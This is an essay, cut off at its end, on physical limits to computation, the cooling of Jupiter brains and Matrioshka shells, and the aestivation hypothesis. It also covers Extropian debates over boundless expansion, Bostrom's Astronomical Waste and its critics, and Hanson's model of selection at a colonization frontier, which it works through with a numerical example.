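where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For Jupiter, counting all its mass as energy, this gives about 3 × 10⁷⁸ bits. Jupiter has about 10⁵⁴ atoms, so the bound allows more than 10²⁴ bits per atom. Moravec had assumed one bit per hundred atoms.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd later worked out what a computer at such limits would be like. According to Lloyd, energy limits a computer's speed, and the number of states its parts can take limits its memory. A kilogram could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but only if all its mass became energy, in conditions like those of a nuclear explosion. Heat limits a machine made of ordinary solid matter to far lower speeds.

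### Getting the heat out

If a ball of computing material doubles in radius, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface to radiate it from. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* turns this into a formula for the largest ball that can cool itself by radiation alone:

R = 3σT⁴ / P

Here P is the heat produced in each cubic metre, T is the surface temperature, and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Sandberg sets T at 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter would melt. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, somewhat more than he gives for the processors of the time, the ball's radius can be at most 29 centimetres. If it produces as much heat per unit of volume as a human brain, the radius can reach two kilometres. A planet-sized ball can produce no more than about ten watts per cubic metre, less than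 a hundredth of the figure for a resting human body.

A reversible machine can be much larger if it runs slowly. The energy wasted on each step falls in proportion to the speed, so the heat produced per second falls with the square of the speed. Sandberg considers a type of circuit that could fill a ball about 470 metres in radius at full speed. At three per cent of full speed, the circuit produces a thousandth of the heat, and the ball can be a thousand times wider. It then holds a billion times as many parts and does about thirty million times as much computing, even though each part is slower. Someone who only wants the most computing in total would therefore have good reason to spread the work over more matter.

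Pumping coolant through a planet-sized computer lets it run faster, but the pipes take up room and the pumps take power. Bradbury estimated that a solid one would spend more than 99.999 per cent of its power on pumping. He also cited a calculation from Drexler's book *Nanosystems* that mechanical logic running at a billion cycles a second would produce 10¹² watts of heat per cubic metre. That was more than half of the world's electricity output at the time, and Drexler thought no possible cooling system could remove it. Bradbury concluded that nobody could run even a solid cubic metre of computronium for very long.

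### What the Sun could pay for

A civilization that captured all of the Sun's light and used it to erase bits at 300 kelvin could erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, because the Sun supplies 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and each erasure takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bremermann's limit for a single kilogram is a thousand times higher, so heat would limit the civilization's computing long before Bremermann's limit did.

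All the energy ends up as heat, which the shell must radiate away. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates 459 watts per square metre, so the shell needs an area of 8.3 × 10²³ square metres. This gives it a radius of 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres, or 1.7 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), a little beyond the orbit of Mars. Light takes 29 minutes to cross from one side to the other.

A colder shell can erase more bits with the same sunlight, but radiates much less from each square metre and so has to be far larger:

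| Shell temperature | Bits erased per second | Radius | Time for light to cross | Mass per square metre, using the four rocky planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 14 kg |
| 100 K | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 15 AU | 4.3 hours | 170 g |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 170 AU | 2 days | 1.4 g |
| 10 K | 4 × 10⁴⁸ | 1,500 AU | 18 days | 0.02 g |

The number of erasures rises only with the square root of the shell's radius. Cooling the shell from 300 to 30 kelvin allows ten times as many erasures but requires a shell a hundred times wider, with ten thousand times the area. The last column shows why the builders would want whole planets. At 30 kelvin, Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars together would provide less than half the weight of a sheet of office paper for each square metre, computers included. The giant planets have over two hundred times as much mass, though most of it is hydrogen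 and helium.

The table assumes the civilization turns nearly all the sunlight into useful power. It covers only single shells, but in the ideal case nested shells would do no better, because each shell can use only the drop in temperature from the shell inside it. With one shell at 300 kelvin and another at 30, the inner one could perform about a tenth of the erasures and the outer one the rest, for the same total as a single perfect shell at 30 kelvin. Bradbury's layers are still useful because real hardware is far from perfect and because the inner shells can do urgent work with short delays.

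The programmer Wei Dai suggested instead separating computation from waste disposal. A single very cold sphere would compute without erasing anything and send its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilization or to black holes. Large black holes are far colder than empty space, so in principle they are excellent places to dump waste. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury called the idea very interesting but expected the central sphere to use up its power pumping coolant.

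### Does delay limit what a mind would take?

The speed of light makes large computers slow to coordinate. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time its parts take for one step. In a human brain, the two times are of the same order. A machine whose parts take a billionth of a second per step must be only centimetres across to keep the same ratio. If it were the size of the Earth, each part would complete about forty million steps while a signal crossed the machine.

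Jeff Davis, a list member, reasoned that if a larger brain thinks more slowly, there should be some best size, and a community of such brains might stop consuming more resources once it reached that size. Bradbury agreed that for a brain, "getting larger has diminishing returns on investment," but he thought it difficult to predict whether consumption would level off. Davis had already noted that consumption would keep rising if the minds produced new minds. Bradbury answered that a mind able to run simulations inside itself might have no need to reproduce outside.

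Delay mainly limits the size of a mind that has to think as one, and does little to limit the total computing a civilization might want. Ten separate shells at 300 kelvin, each around its own star, can erase as many bits as one shell at 30 kelvin, and a message can cross each one in a hundredth of the time. For work that divides easily, such as running many separate minds, a civilization could thus do better by building smaller computers around more stars than by enlarging its first one.

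Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and Bradbury took the other side in "Galactic gradients, postbiological evolution and the apparent failure of SETI" (2006). They assumed that advanced civilizations come to value information processing above all. Such a civilization would want cold surroundings, so it would tend to move to the outer parts of the galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm its radiators. It would focus on efficiency and stay compact instead of building an empire. The need for cold is a good reason to move only if the computers run close to the temperature of space, because a radiator at 300 kelvin works about equally well almost anywhere in the galaxy. The case for staying compact is also incomplete, because a civilization that has made its first computer as efficient as possible could still double its computing by building a second.

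The futurist John Smart goes further in "The transcension hypothesis" (2012). He expects civilizations to keep making their computers smaller, denser and faster until they approach the density of black holes and effectively leave the visible universe. Light delay favours small machines, and minds running millions of times faster than ours might find the outside world unbearably slow. But Sandberg points out that a civilization can think more slowly than its members. The members might find the universe frozen while the civilization, thinking over years or centuries, found it moving at a convenient speed. Smart's hypothesis also requires nearly every civilization to lose interest in outside matter, which does not follow from a preference for fast computers.

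### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilization might be able to compute more by waiting for the universe to cool. Bradbury noted in 1999 that software minds could suspend themselves, using energy only to repair damage. Sandberg and colleagues developed this idea into an explanation of why we see no aliens. They called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

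Faint radiation left over from the Big Bang fills the universe. It is now at about 2.7 kelvin and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, a hundred times the present age of the universe, its temperature will settle at around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as one used now. A suspended mind would experience the wait as an instant.

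This is a reason to delay using resources, but hardly to leave them alone. The sleepers in the hypothesis first expand to secure enough raw material, then settle down. They must also agree among themselves to wait, and must protect their territory while they do. Sandberg and his co-authors expect them to suppress natural processes that would waste what they are saving.

Bennett, by then a leading authority on the physics of computing, replied with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argued that the supposed gain from waiting rests on the mistaken assumption that the disorder from erased bits has to go into the background radiation, when today's universe has many other places to put it.

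An engine driven by heat flowing from a hot tank to a cold one can power the erasing of bits, with the disorder going into the cold tank, until the two tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how far from balance the tanks were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. The civilization can do this now without giving up any later gain. The universe is full of such imbalances, so waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every imbalance within it.

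Bennett and colleagues found that cooling gives a further reason to expand. A civilization could build a large insulated container and trap today's background radiation inside. As the sky cools, this radiation stays warmer than newly trapped radiation, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Each new container needs matter, but matter that is useless for anything else will do. A civilization that wanted as much computing as possible would therefore have reason to control even the parts of the universe that are "thermalized and inert." They add that the same reasoning applies to any project that uses up order, such as galaxy-scale art.

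The two papers disagree about when to spend resources, but in both, a civilization that wants the most computing should gather them early. Sandberg and colleagues justify this by assuming that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. However, a civilization that only wanted to prove a fixed list of theorems could build a computer large enough for the list and leave the other stars alone.

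## Boundless expansion as an Extropian value

How much matter advanced minds take depends partly on what they value. Moravec tried to predict what minds in space would do, while Max More wrote about what people ought to want and listed expansion first. The two claims are independent, since competition could force minds to spread even if that made everyone worse off, and spreading could be good even if nobody ever did it.

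### What the principle covered

More set out the movement's values in the Extropian Principles, which he revised several times. The Lifeboat Foundation has reposted the opening of version 2.01, from August 1992. That version's first principle, Boundless Expansion, begins with more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", followed by an unlimited lifespan and the removal of natural, social, biological and psychological limits. It mentions space only at the end, with "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence." By version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) had changed "personal power" to "effectiveness" and "infinite existence" to "advancing without end".

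Most of this concerns personal growth, and an Extropian could pursue nearly all of it without leaving Earth. Max More did not call for turning planets into computers. But he named no point at which anyone would have enough, and he was proud of that: "Where others say enough is enough, we say: Forward! Upward! Outward!"

More also defined extropy as a measure of eight things, including energy and growth. Lyle Burkhead, a member of the mailing list, objected the day after More posted the document there. In a reply also titled *The Extropian Principles*, Burkhead (1996) wrote that he could see why someone would want more intelligence or vitality, but not why anyone should want more energy or economic growth "no matter what", or why More treated this as an axiom.

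Burkhead had found a place where More seemed to treat a means as a final goal. If energy is part of what extropy measures, then using more of it is an improvement even when it achieves nothing else. Two years later, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defined extropy by a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. It dropped energy and growth from the definition, and later listed economic growth as something that continual improvement "will involve". This version gives an Extropian less reason to want resources for their own sake, though Burkhead's message may or may not have influenced the change.

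### Why resource limits seemed no obstacle

"Resource limits are not immutable," More wrote in version 2.6. He had two main reasons, markets and space. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people waste less of it, manufacturers switch to glass fibre or aluminium, and mining companies look for new deposits. More thought this process removed "any need for a brake on growth and progress". His reading list included *The Ultimate Resource* by the economist Julian Simon, who argued that human ingenuity keeps overcoming shortages. More also expected migration into space to "immensely enlarge" the supply of energy and materials. He added that people who expected to live for centuries would take better care of their surroundings.

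This argument is reasonable for the next few centuries, since only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, but it does not support endless growth. If a civilization that already used the Sun's whole output kept increasing its energy use by one per cent a year, it would need the output of the entire galaxy after about 2,550 years, and light takes far longer than that to cross the galaxy.

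Geometry makes the problem worse. If a civilization spreads in all directions at the speed of light, its territory after t years is a sphere with a radius of t light years, and the volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t each year. The growth rate is one per cent a year after 300 years and a tenth of a per cent after 3,000. Growth in resources at a constant percentage rate must therefore stop early in the expansion. "Advancing without end" could still mean becoming wiser or getting more out of each joule, but neither needs much space.

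Markets also conserve only what somebody owns, which is why More wanted private owners for the air and the oceans. Unclaimed asteroids raise the same problem, because anyone who leaves one alone may lose it to someone else, whereas an owner who expects the price of metal to rise can leave it alone for a century. In the Principles, More did not explain how anyone would come to own matter in space or who would enforce the claim.

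### Spontaneous order and respect for rights

Another of the principles, Spontaneous Order, made the question of enforcement harder. A spontaneous order arises from many separate decisions without anyone designing it, as market prices do. Max More hoped that society was moving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" and towards a network of independent agents who coordinate through trade. He had "no use" for central control by experts, and he rejected coercion even for the good of the whole.

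If several groups are racing to claim the same matter, an authority that rations claims is one obvious way to stop the race. More opposed such authorities both because he thought no group of experts could know enough to run an economy and because he objected morally to coercion. The first objection is strong against a planner who has to set millions of prices, but weak against a simple rule such as "leave every second star alone", which takes very little knowledge. The moral objection is the one that matters here, because it applies to simple rules as much as to complicated ones.

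More placed limits on how Extropians should behave. They should seek "neither to rule others nor to be ruled", let other people live as they chose, and be benevolent towards everyone who respected their rights. He expected them to learn the benefits of cooperation by studying game theory. An Extropian who followed these rules could not take an inhabited asteroid from one of Moravec's Exes, no matter how much better the Extropian could use it.

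These limits restrict the methods of expansion but leave its extent open. Converting an empty star system violates nobody's rights, unless later arrivals have some claim to a share. The philosopher John Locke thought people may take unowned things only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Version 2.6 contains no such condition.

In version 3.0 More replaced Spontaneous Order with a milder principle, Open Society. He now favoured the rule of law, preferred "bargaining over battling", and accepted strict institutions as long as people could leave them. Colonists who followed this version could sign a treaty to keep some of the galaxy wild, but they would find it harder to justify enforcing it on anyone who hadn't signed.

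### From Boundless Expansion to Perpetual Progress

More was already looking for a new name for the first principle in August 1996. He told the list he liked "limitless improvement", partly because people kept confusing the existing names and inventing a principle of "boundless optimism". Another member, Eric Watt Forste, proposed "unlimited progress", which he thought closer to the movement's classical-liberal roots. Forste disliked "boundless evolution" because biologists use "evolution" as a value-neutral word, and More agreed. They wanted a word that meant improvement, whereas Moravec's cosmic competition guaranteed only change.

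Two years later, More (1998) posted a draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0*, which had seven principles instead of five, and said he wanted a slightly more sober style. He renamed Boundless Expansion Perpetual Progress but kept the phrase "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" under the new heading. He replaced "Resource limits are not immutable" with the calmer statement that Extropians saw no shortage of resources for growth.

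In June 2000, More (2000) gave another reason for the change. Several people had disliked the old name because it suggested that Extropians wanted to "pave over the universe". He also worried that "expansion" sounded imperialist, but thought it conveyed the idea of many different paths better than "progress" did, and he asked for suggestions. Sandberg replied that the old name had been better. He agreed that the movement had to avoid the "pave the universe meme", which people too readily ascribed to it, but saw no reason to abandon a good term for that reason. He also missed the simple mnemonic "best do it so", spelled by the initials of the five old principles.

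Elaine Walker was more upset. In *v2.5 vs v3.0* (Walker 2000), she told the list that she had been chanting Boundless Expansion, Dynamic Optimism and Spontaneous Order for years, and that all three were now gone. She found the new principles politically correct and lacking in grit. "PRACTICAL optimism is not going to get us into space," she wrote, "and that is the focus of my life."

None of them defended paving over the universe, and More and Sandberg both thought outsiders had misunderstood. But a reader who knew that Extropians wanted to expand without bounds, and that some of them were writing about giant computers, could reasonably connect the two.

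### The argument over dismantling the planets

On 8 May 2002 Amara Graps invited list members to send in ideas for missions to the outer solar system, for a scientific conference on Jupiter. Bradbury asked how the scientists would react to a proposal to start designing nanobots that would take the planets apart and turn them into computronium "as rapidly as possible". He looked forward to reading funding applications to launch a probe to Pluto immediately, on the grounds that Pluto would be gone by 2060. He suggested that people could donate spare computer time to the design work under the name PlanetaryDismantlingDesign@Home.

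He was partly joking, but others took up the idea. A member who wrote as Technotranscendence thought everyone could get what they wanted. People could record the planets' structure in full detail before dismantling them, and planetary scientists could then experiment on simulations. Graps answered that scientists need data and theory to build an accurate simulation, and more data to check it. Bradbury replied that anyone able to disassemble planets could also assemble them. He would build a young copy of Jupiter's moon Europa, put it in orbit around a black hole with the mass of Jupiter, and run the experiment for several billion years. He thought the money for a Europa probe would be better spent on the nanobots.

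Samantha Atkins pointed out that this does not follow. She said she could take apart many things that she could not put back together, and that nobody yet knew how to restore even a damaged ecosystem on Earth. "Sometimes you are a very scary man," she told Bradbury. Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant, complained that he had thought Extropians liked space exploration. He wanted to go into space, and no simulation would make him want to stay at home.

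Atkins had the stronger argument about rebuilding Europa. Its present state depends on billions of years of particular events, and someone without a record of them could build a similar moon but not the same one. Bradbury could accept this and still say that the computing was worth more than the moon.

Newstrom and Bradbury both applied the old first principle, but Newstrom took expanding into the universe to mean going there, while Bradbury took it to mean using what was there. More had hoped for progress along many paths at once, but the two men wanted incompatible things for Jupiter. Bradbury half-seriously imagined a "Systems Science Council" that would reallocate the planet to more useful purposes, the kind of central authority More had rejected in 1996. The ban on violating rights could not settle the conflict either, because nobody lived on Jupiter or owned it.

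### Astronomical waste

The Extropians usually recommended expansion for the benefit of those who would carry it out. Nick Bostrom instead argued for it on behalf of people who might otherwise never exist. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with suns that are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". A civilization could use this energy to support people with good lives, so every year of delay in colonizing space means fewer such lives.

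He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, in two ways. For the larger estimate, he assumed that people run as software. He took the computing power available from one star as 10⁴² operations a second, a figure from Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains, and divided it by 10¹⁷ operations a second for each human brain. For the smaller estimate, he assumed ordinary biological humans.

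| | People as software | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People around each star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost for each second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last row follows from the one above it if each life lasts about a century. Bradbury's figure is modest by physical standards, because a single shell at 300 kelvin could erase more than 100,000 bits for each operation in that figure. Bostrom also mentioned Ćirković's estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but thought it assumed too much, since no known technology could use all the order the universe is losing.

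The moral premises matter more than the exact numbers. Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living, that a good life is no less valuable because many other people also have one, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place. On these premises, twice the resources can do twice the good, so a civilization never reaches a point where it has enough resources.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of that total, while extinction loses all of it. One percentage point of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to lower the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point. According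 to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers who use his title typically mean the loss from an expansion that fails, not from one that comes late.

Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but the rate would have to be tiny. At one per cent a year, a life ten thousand years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ of a life today, so even 10³⁸ such lives would count for less than one. Light takes more than a hundred million years to cross the supercluster, so anyone who discounts at ordinary rates can ignore its distant stars. Most utilitarians reject discounting of this kind, since it is hard to see why the date of someone's life should affect its importance.

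### Objections from population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Many philosophers in the field hold a person-affecting view, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist are not deprived of anything, so on this view it is not bad to leave star systems empty.

Bostrom argued that what a person-affecting utilitarian should do depends on whether anyone now alive might live to see the colonies. If nobody will, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, which he called a large disaster but one of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. Even a one per cent chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the colonies changes the calculation, because they might live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds. Such a utilitarian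 then has reason to want technology quickly, before those people die of old age, and must weigh speed against safety. This is close to More's own hope of an unlimited lifespan. The argument works only if a person can keep benefiting from more and more resources. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with much less money, but thought that longer lives and larger minds might be different.

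The total view, on which more good lives always make the world better, has a well-known difficulty. Ten trillion people whose lives each have a value of 1 have ten times the total value of ten billion people whose lives each have a value of 100. The total view therefore ranks the larger group higher, although every life in it is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Bostrom expected an advanced civilization to give its members good lives. But if he is right that the total is what matters, the civilization ought to choose drab lives with a hundredth of the value if the same energy could run a thousand times as many of them.

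On the total view, the argument also depends on future lives being good. Bostrom considered this an undemanding assumption, because most people think even present lives are usually worth living. If the colonies contained more misery than happiness, the same multiplication would make expansion catastrophic.

Another objection concerns the figure of ten million years, which depends on the risk of extinction falling to nearly zero and staying there. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level in every later century, humanity would last about five more centuries on average. Lowering the risk in the first century by one percentage point would then add about six years, not ten million. Bostrom can reply that colonies would make everyone safer,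 since a disaster on one planet need not reach the others. That may be true of asteroids and epidemics, but it is less clearly true of wars or of any danger that can travel as fast as the colonists did.

### Recent critics and their answers

AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres coined the word TESCREAL for a group of outlooks that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics). Their 2024 paper, introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the values behind the drive to build human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

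Torres objects that longtermism treats the non-birth of trillions of future people as worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Almost any harm to living people looks small compared with 10³⁸ future lives, so Torres asks what could be "off the table" for protecting them.

The fullest answer comes from the writer Ozy Brennan, who accepts in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that these groups share premises but denies that they share a creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Brennan finds little evidence that longtermists harm people now for the sake of people in the far future, and notes that large funders in the movement support both. Giving weight to people who do not exist yet is also common sense, as when governments limit pollution that will do most of its damage later.

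This is a good defence of how most longtermists behave, but a weaker defence of the argument they accept. Brennan grants that people who follow such reasoning usually stop before it reaches something monstrous, and that they have trouble finding a principled place to stop. Brennan also lists as a common Silicon Valley assumption that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". More and Burkhead were arguing about whether they should.

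The astrophysicist Adam Becker attacks that assumption in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In the Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), he says that people are not going to settle space and that doing so would not make things better. He also thinks that uploading rests on a mistake about what we are, because it treats the body as a kind of space suit for the mind. If he is right about uploading, that undermines Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ people but not his estimate of 10²³.

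Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, both targets of Becker's criticism, want different things from space. Undark (2025) reports that Musk's reasons for settling Mars include having a backup in case the Earth becomes uninhabitable, whereas Bezos would "love to see a trillion humans living in the solar system". The need for a backup would justify only a few secure colonies. Bezos's reason is closer to Bostrom's, and his trillion is a hundred times the number of biological people that Bostrom allotted to an average star.

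Becker also argues that dangers such as nuclear war and climate change are political problems that technology alone will not solve. Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, who summarised the chapter on longtermism in *More everything forever a new book critique of EA*, calls this a familiar left-wing critique. He answers that nearly all utilitarians accept ordinary rules about honesty and harm, and that no theory of population ethics satisfies everyone. He is not a longtermist, and he shares Becker's dislike of arguments that rest on tiny chances of enormous gains.

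Becker calls filling space with people imperialist, the reaction More had feared from readers. Empires wrong the people they conquer, so the charge is weak if the stars are uninhabited. It is stronger as a complaint about who decides, because a small group that reached the nearby stars first could decide how to use everyone's share of the matter there, and people who would have preferred to leave some of it alone could not reverse that decision.

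## Hanson's 1998 model of the colonization frontier

If nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, whoever arrives first gets it. Robin Hanson worked out what kind of colonist this rule would favour over many generations. Colonists in his model don't attack each other, so slow ones lose out only because others reach the good places first, whereas in Moravec's scenario a stronger neighbour may eat a slow mind.

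### Where the paper came from

Hanson (1998) announced *Burning the Cosmic Commons* on the Extropians list on 17 March and dated a revised version 1 July. On the title page, Hanson credits the idea to Carl Feynman, a computer engineer and Richard Feynman's son, who had remarked that a selection effect might eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Hanson also thanks Bostrom, Sandberg, Finney, Leitl and Wei Dai. By March 1999 the planetary science journal *Icarus* had asked for revisions, according to another of Hanson's posts to the list, *Burning Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1999). A later bibliography still lists the paper as unpublished.

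Hanson wrote the paper partly because he thought astronomers were guessing about alien societies. Some assumed that life fills every available niche. Others expected advanced civilizations to outgrow expansion, and supported this with selection arguments. The Harvard astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive its limits. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonize much of the galaxy.

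Those arguments concern which civilizations survive at home, while Hanson asked which colonists would be at the frontier. The answers can be quite different, because a few restless colonists are enough to start a frontier even if their civilization is peaceful and mostly content to stay where it is.

### What the model assumes

Hanson imagines space as a near-empty desert with scattered oases, his word for sites with usable resources, such as star systems. A seed is a craft that lands at an oasis and grows a colony there. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), a later, non-mathematical account, suggests that a seed might be anywhere from the size of a pollen grain to the size of a battleship. The colony eventually launches its own seeds, which fly well past the nearest oases before they land. As this repeats, a wave of colonization spreads outward, and its outermost part is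 the leading edge.

For selection to shape the frontier, colonists must differ in their values, or their values must be able to change, so that somebody tries each faster way of travelling. Colonies must also be free to act on their values. If a central government could make every colony wait a thousand years before launching, no colony would try the fast strategies.

Hanson's model assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases. He thought this especially likely at the leading edge, where rule-breakers would be travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The assumption also makes the problem much easier. Hanson told Wei Dai that without property rights, selection alone was enough to predict behaviour and values. If property rights could change behaviour, he would need to know what the colonists wanted, and he was not sure how to predict that.

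Hanson assumes that technology no longer changes, which is plausible if colonists already know the laws of physics and have explored most of the useful designs. He also assumes that colonization continues for a long time without meeting a colonization wave from elsewhere, because selection cannot do much in two or three generations.

To simplify the mathematics, Hanson also assumes that oases are evenly spread and, for most of the paper, identical, and that there is one kind of resource. Colonists are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average number of successful seeds, not how much that number might vary. All colonies have the same preferences. This is consistent with the assumption of varied values, because values vary at the start of the process and Hanson expects selection to leave uniform preferences at the frontier.

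The model depends on many conditions. In 2008 Hanson gave at least a five per cent chance that they would apply well to at least five per cent of our descendants in a million years. He considered that good for a forecast so far ahead, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that expansion must happen this way.

### The condition at the leading edge

Hanson's central result needs only a few quantities:

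| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Distance a seed flies before it lands |
| v | Speed of the seed in flight |
| h | Hardness of the seed, which helps it to survive dust and radiation |
| s | Time a colony grows before it launches seeds |
| T | Time from one landing to the next, equal to s + x/v |
| R | Resources of the colony when it launches, after paying for the launcher |
| C | Cost of each seed, which depends on v and h |
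| A | Number of seeds launched for each one that survives the flight, which depends on x, v and h |
| G | Average number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight |

The time a seed needs to stop at its new oasis counts as part of s.

A colony with resources R can launch R/C seeds. One in A survives, so R/(C·A) arrive on average. R depends on how long the colony has been growing, and that time is T − x/v, the whole cycle minus the flight. This gives

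G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A)

Each generation lands x further out than its parents and T later, so a family of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T. The colonists at a stable leading edge are the ones whose choices

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

The condition G ≥ 1 keeps the family from dying out. At the very front, nearly every oasis is still empty, so a seed that survives the flight will probably find one to colonize.

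If a family at the front had G = 3, its numbers would triple every generation. Members that launched a little earlier or aimed a little further would lose more seeds, but could still average more than one survivor while moving faster than their relatives. Their descendants would eventually replace the original family at the front. This can happen again as long as G is above 1. A family with G below 1 may move faster still, but it eventually dies out. The only stable value is therefore G = 1, meaning that on average one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony.

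Strictly, this applies only to a flat front. A spherical front grows as it advances, so more seeds must survive to cover it. If each flight is 100 light years, a front with a radius of 1,000 light years needs about 1.21 survivors per colony to stay equally dense. At a radius of 10,000 light years it needs about 1.02, so the correction becomes small as the front grows.

There is also a rule for how long to stay. The time in flight is x/v however the journey is divided, so for a given seed speed, colonists can gain only by spending fewer years on the ground per light year travelled. Let g be the rate at which a colony's resources are growing when it launches, and m the rate at which seeds are dying, per light year, when they land. One more year of growth pays for the extra losses on another g/m light years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as this exceeds the average distance gained per year of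 waiting so far, x/s. At the best moment to leave, the two are equal, so

s/x = m/g

and the speed of the front, w, follows from

1/w = 1/v + m/g

The front moves more slowly than the seeds because of the stops, and fast growth or safe travel makes the stops matter less.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Hanson's. Let a colony's resources be R = (s/10 years)¹⁰, measured in seeds, so that C = 1. The colony has enough resources for one seed after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. Let A = e^(x/10 light years), where e is about 2.718, so that about 63 per cent of the remaining seeds die in every ten light years of flight. All seeds travel at half the speed of light.

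Setting G = 1 means that a colony flies its seeds as far as it can while still expecting one to survive. The distance is then 100 light years times the natural logarithm of s/10. Colonies that wait for different lengths of time do as follows:

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light years) | Years per generation | Speed of advance (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
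| 15 | 58 | 41 | 96 | 0.422 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 69 | 159 | 0.437 |
| 27.2 | about 22,000 | 100 | 227 | 0.440 |
| 40 | about 1.05 million | 139 | 317 | 0.437 |
| 60 | about 60 million | 179 | 418 | 0.428 |

The best length of stay for a colony is about 27 years. A colony that leaves after 15 years has too few seeds to fly far, so its descendants have to stop often. One that stays for 60 years can fly much farther, but the extra distance doesn't make up for the wait.

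If a colony sends its 22,000 seeds only 80 light years, about seven survive, and its descendants advance at 0.427 of light speed. If it sends them 110 light years instead, its descendants advance at 0.445, higher than any speed in the table. But each colony then leaves only 0.37 successors on average, so 22,000 colonies would dwindle to one after ten generations.

Under the best strategy, a colony builds about 22,000 seeds and loses all but one. Every colony around it does the same, and the number of colonies at the front doesn't grow. Hanson describes this as great growth at the oases matched by great death between them. The "burning" in his title refers partly to colonists turning everything they gather into seeds, nearly all of which die.

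Now consider a rival that always keeps half its resources for something else, perhaps art or comfort. It has to grow twice as large to launch the same number of seeds. At this stage resources are growing by about 37 per cent a year, or 44 per cent with compounding, so doubling takes only two more years. Rivals that keep other shares also do best by launching about 22,000 seeds over 100 light years, after a longer wait:

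| Share kept for other uses | Years at each oasis | Speed of advance | Years behind after 10,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 0.440 | 0 |
| Half | 29.1 | 0.436 | 195 |
| 90 per cent | 34.2 | 0.427 | 704 |
| 99 per cent | 43.1 | 0.411 | 1,590 |

The rival that keeps half loses less than one per cent of its speed. After 10,000 light years and a hundred generations, it is about 195 years behind. The leaders have time to land, grow and leave again before it arrives, even though nobody has fought the rival or told it to stop making art.

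Selection takes many generations to act on such a small difference. Suppose luck typically makes each generation arrive 20 years early or late. These accidents partly cancel, so their total along a single line of descent grows with the square root of the number of generations. After 100 generations it is about 200 years, as much as the rival has lost through its habits, so some of the rival's descendants may still be near the front. After 900 generations, roughly enough to cross the Milky Way, the rival has lost nearly 1,800 years through its habits, while luck accounts for only about 600.

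A colonist that kept only one per cent for other uses would lose about 25 years over the same 900 generations, too little for selection to have much effect. Selection at the frontier works reliably against large diversions, but small ones may persist for as long as the galaxy lasts.

### Tough seeds and late departures

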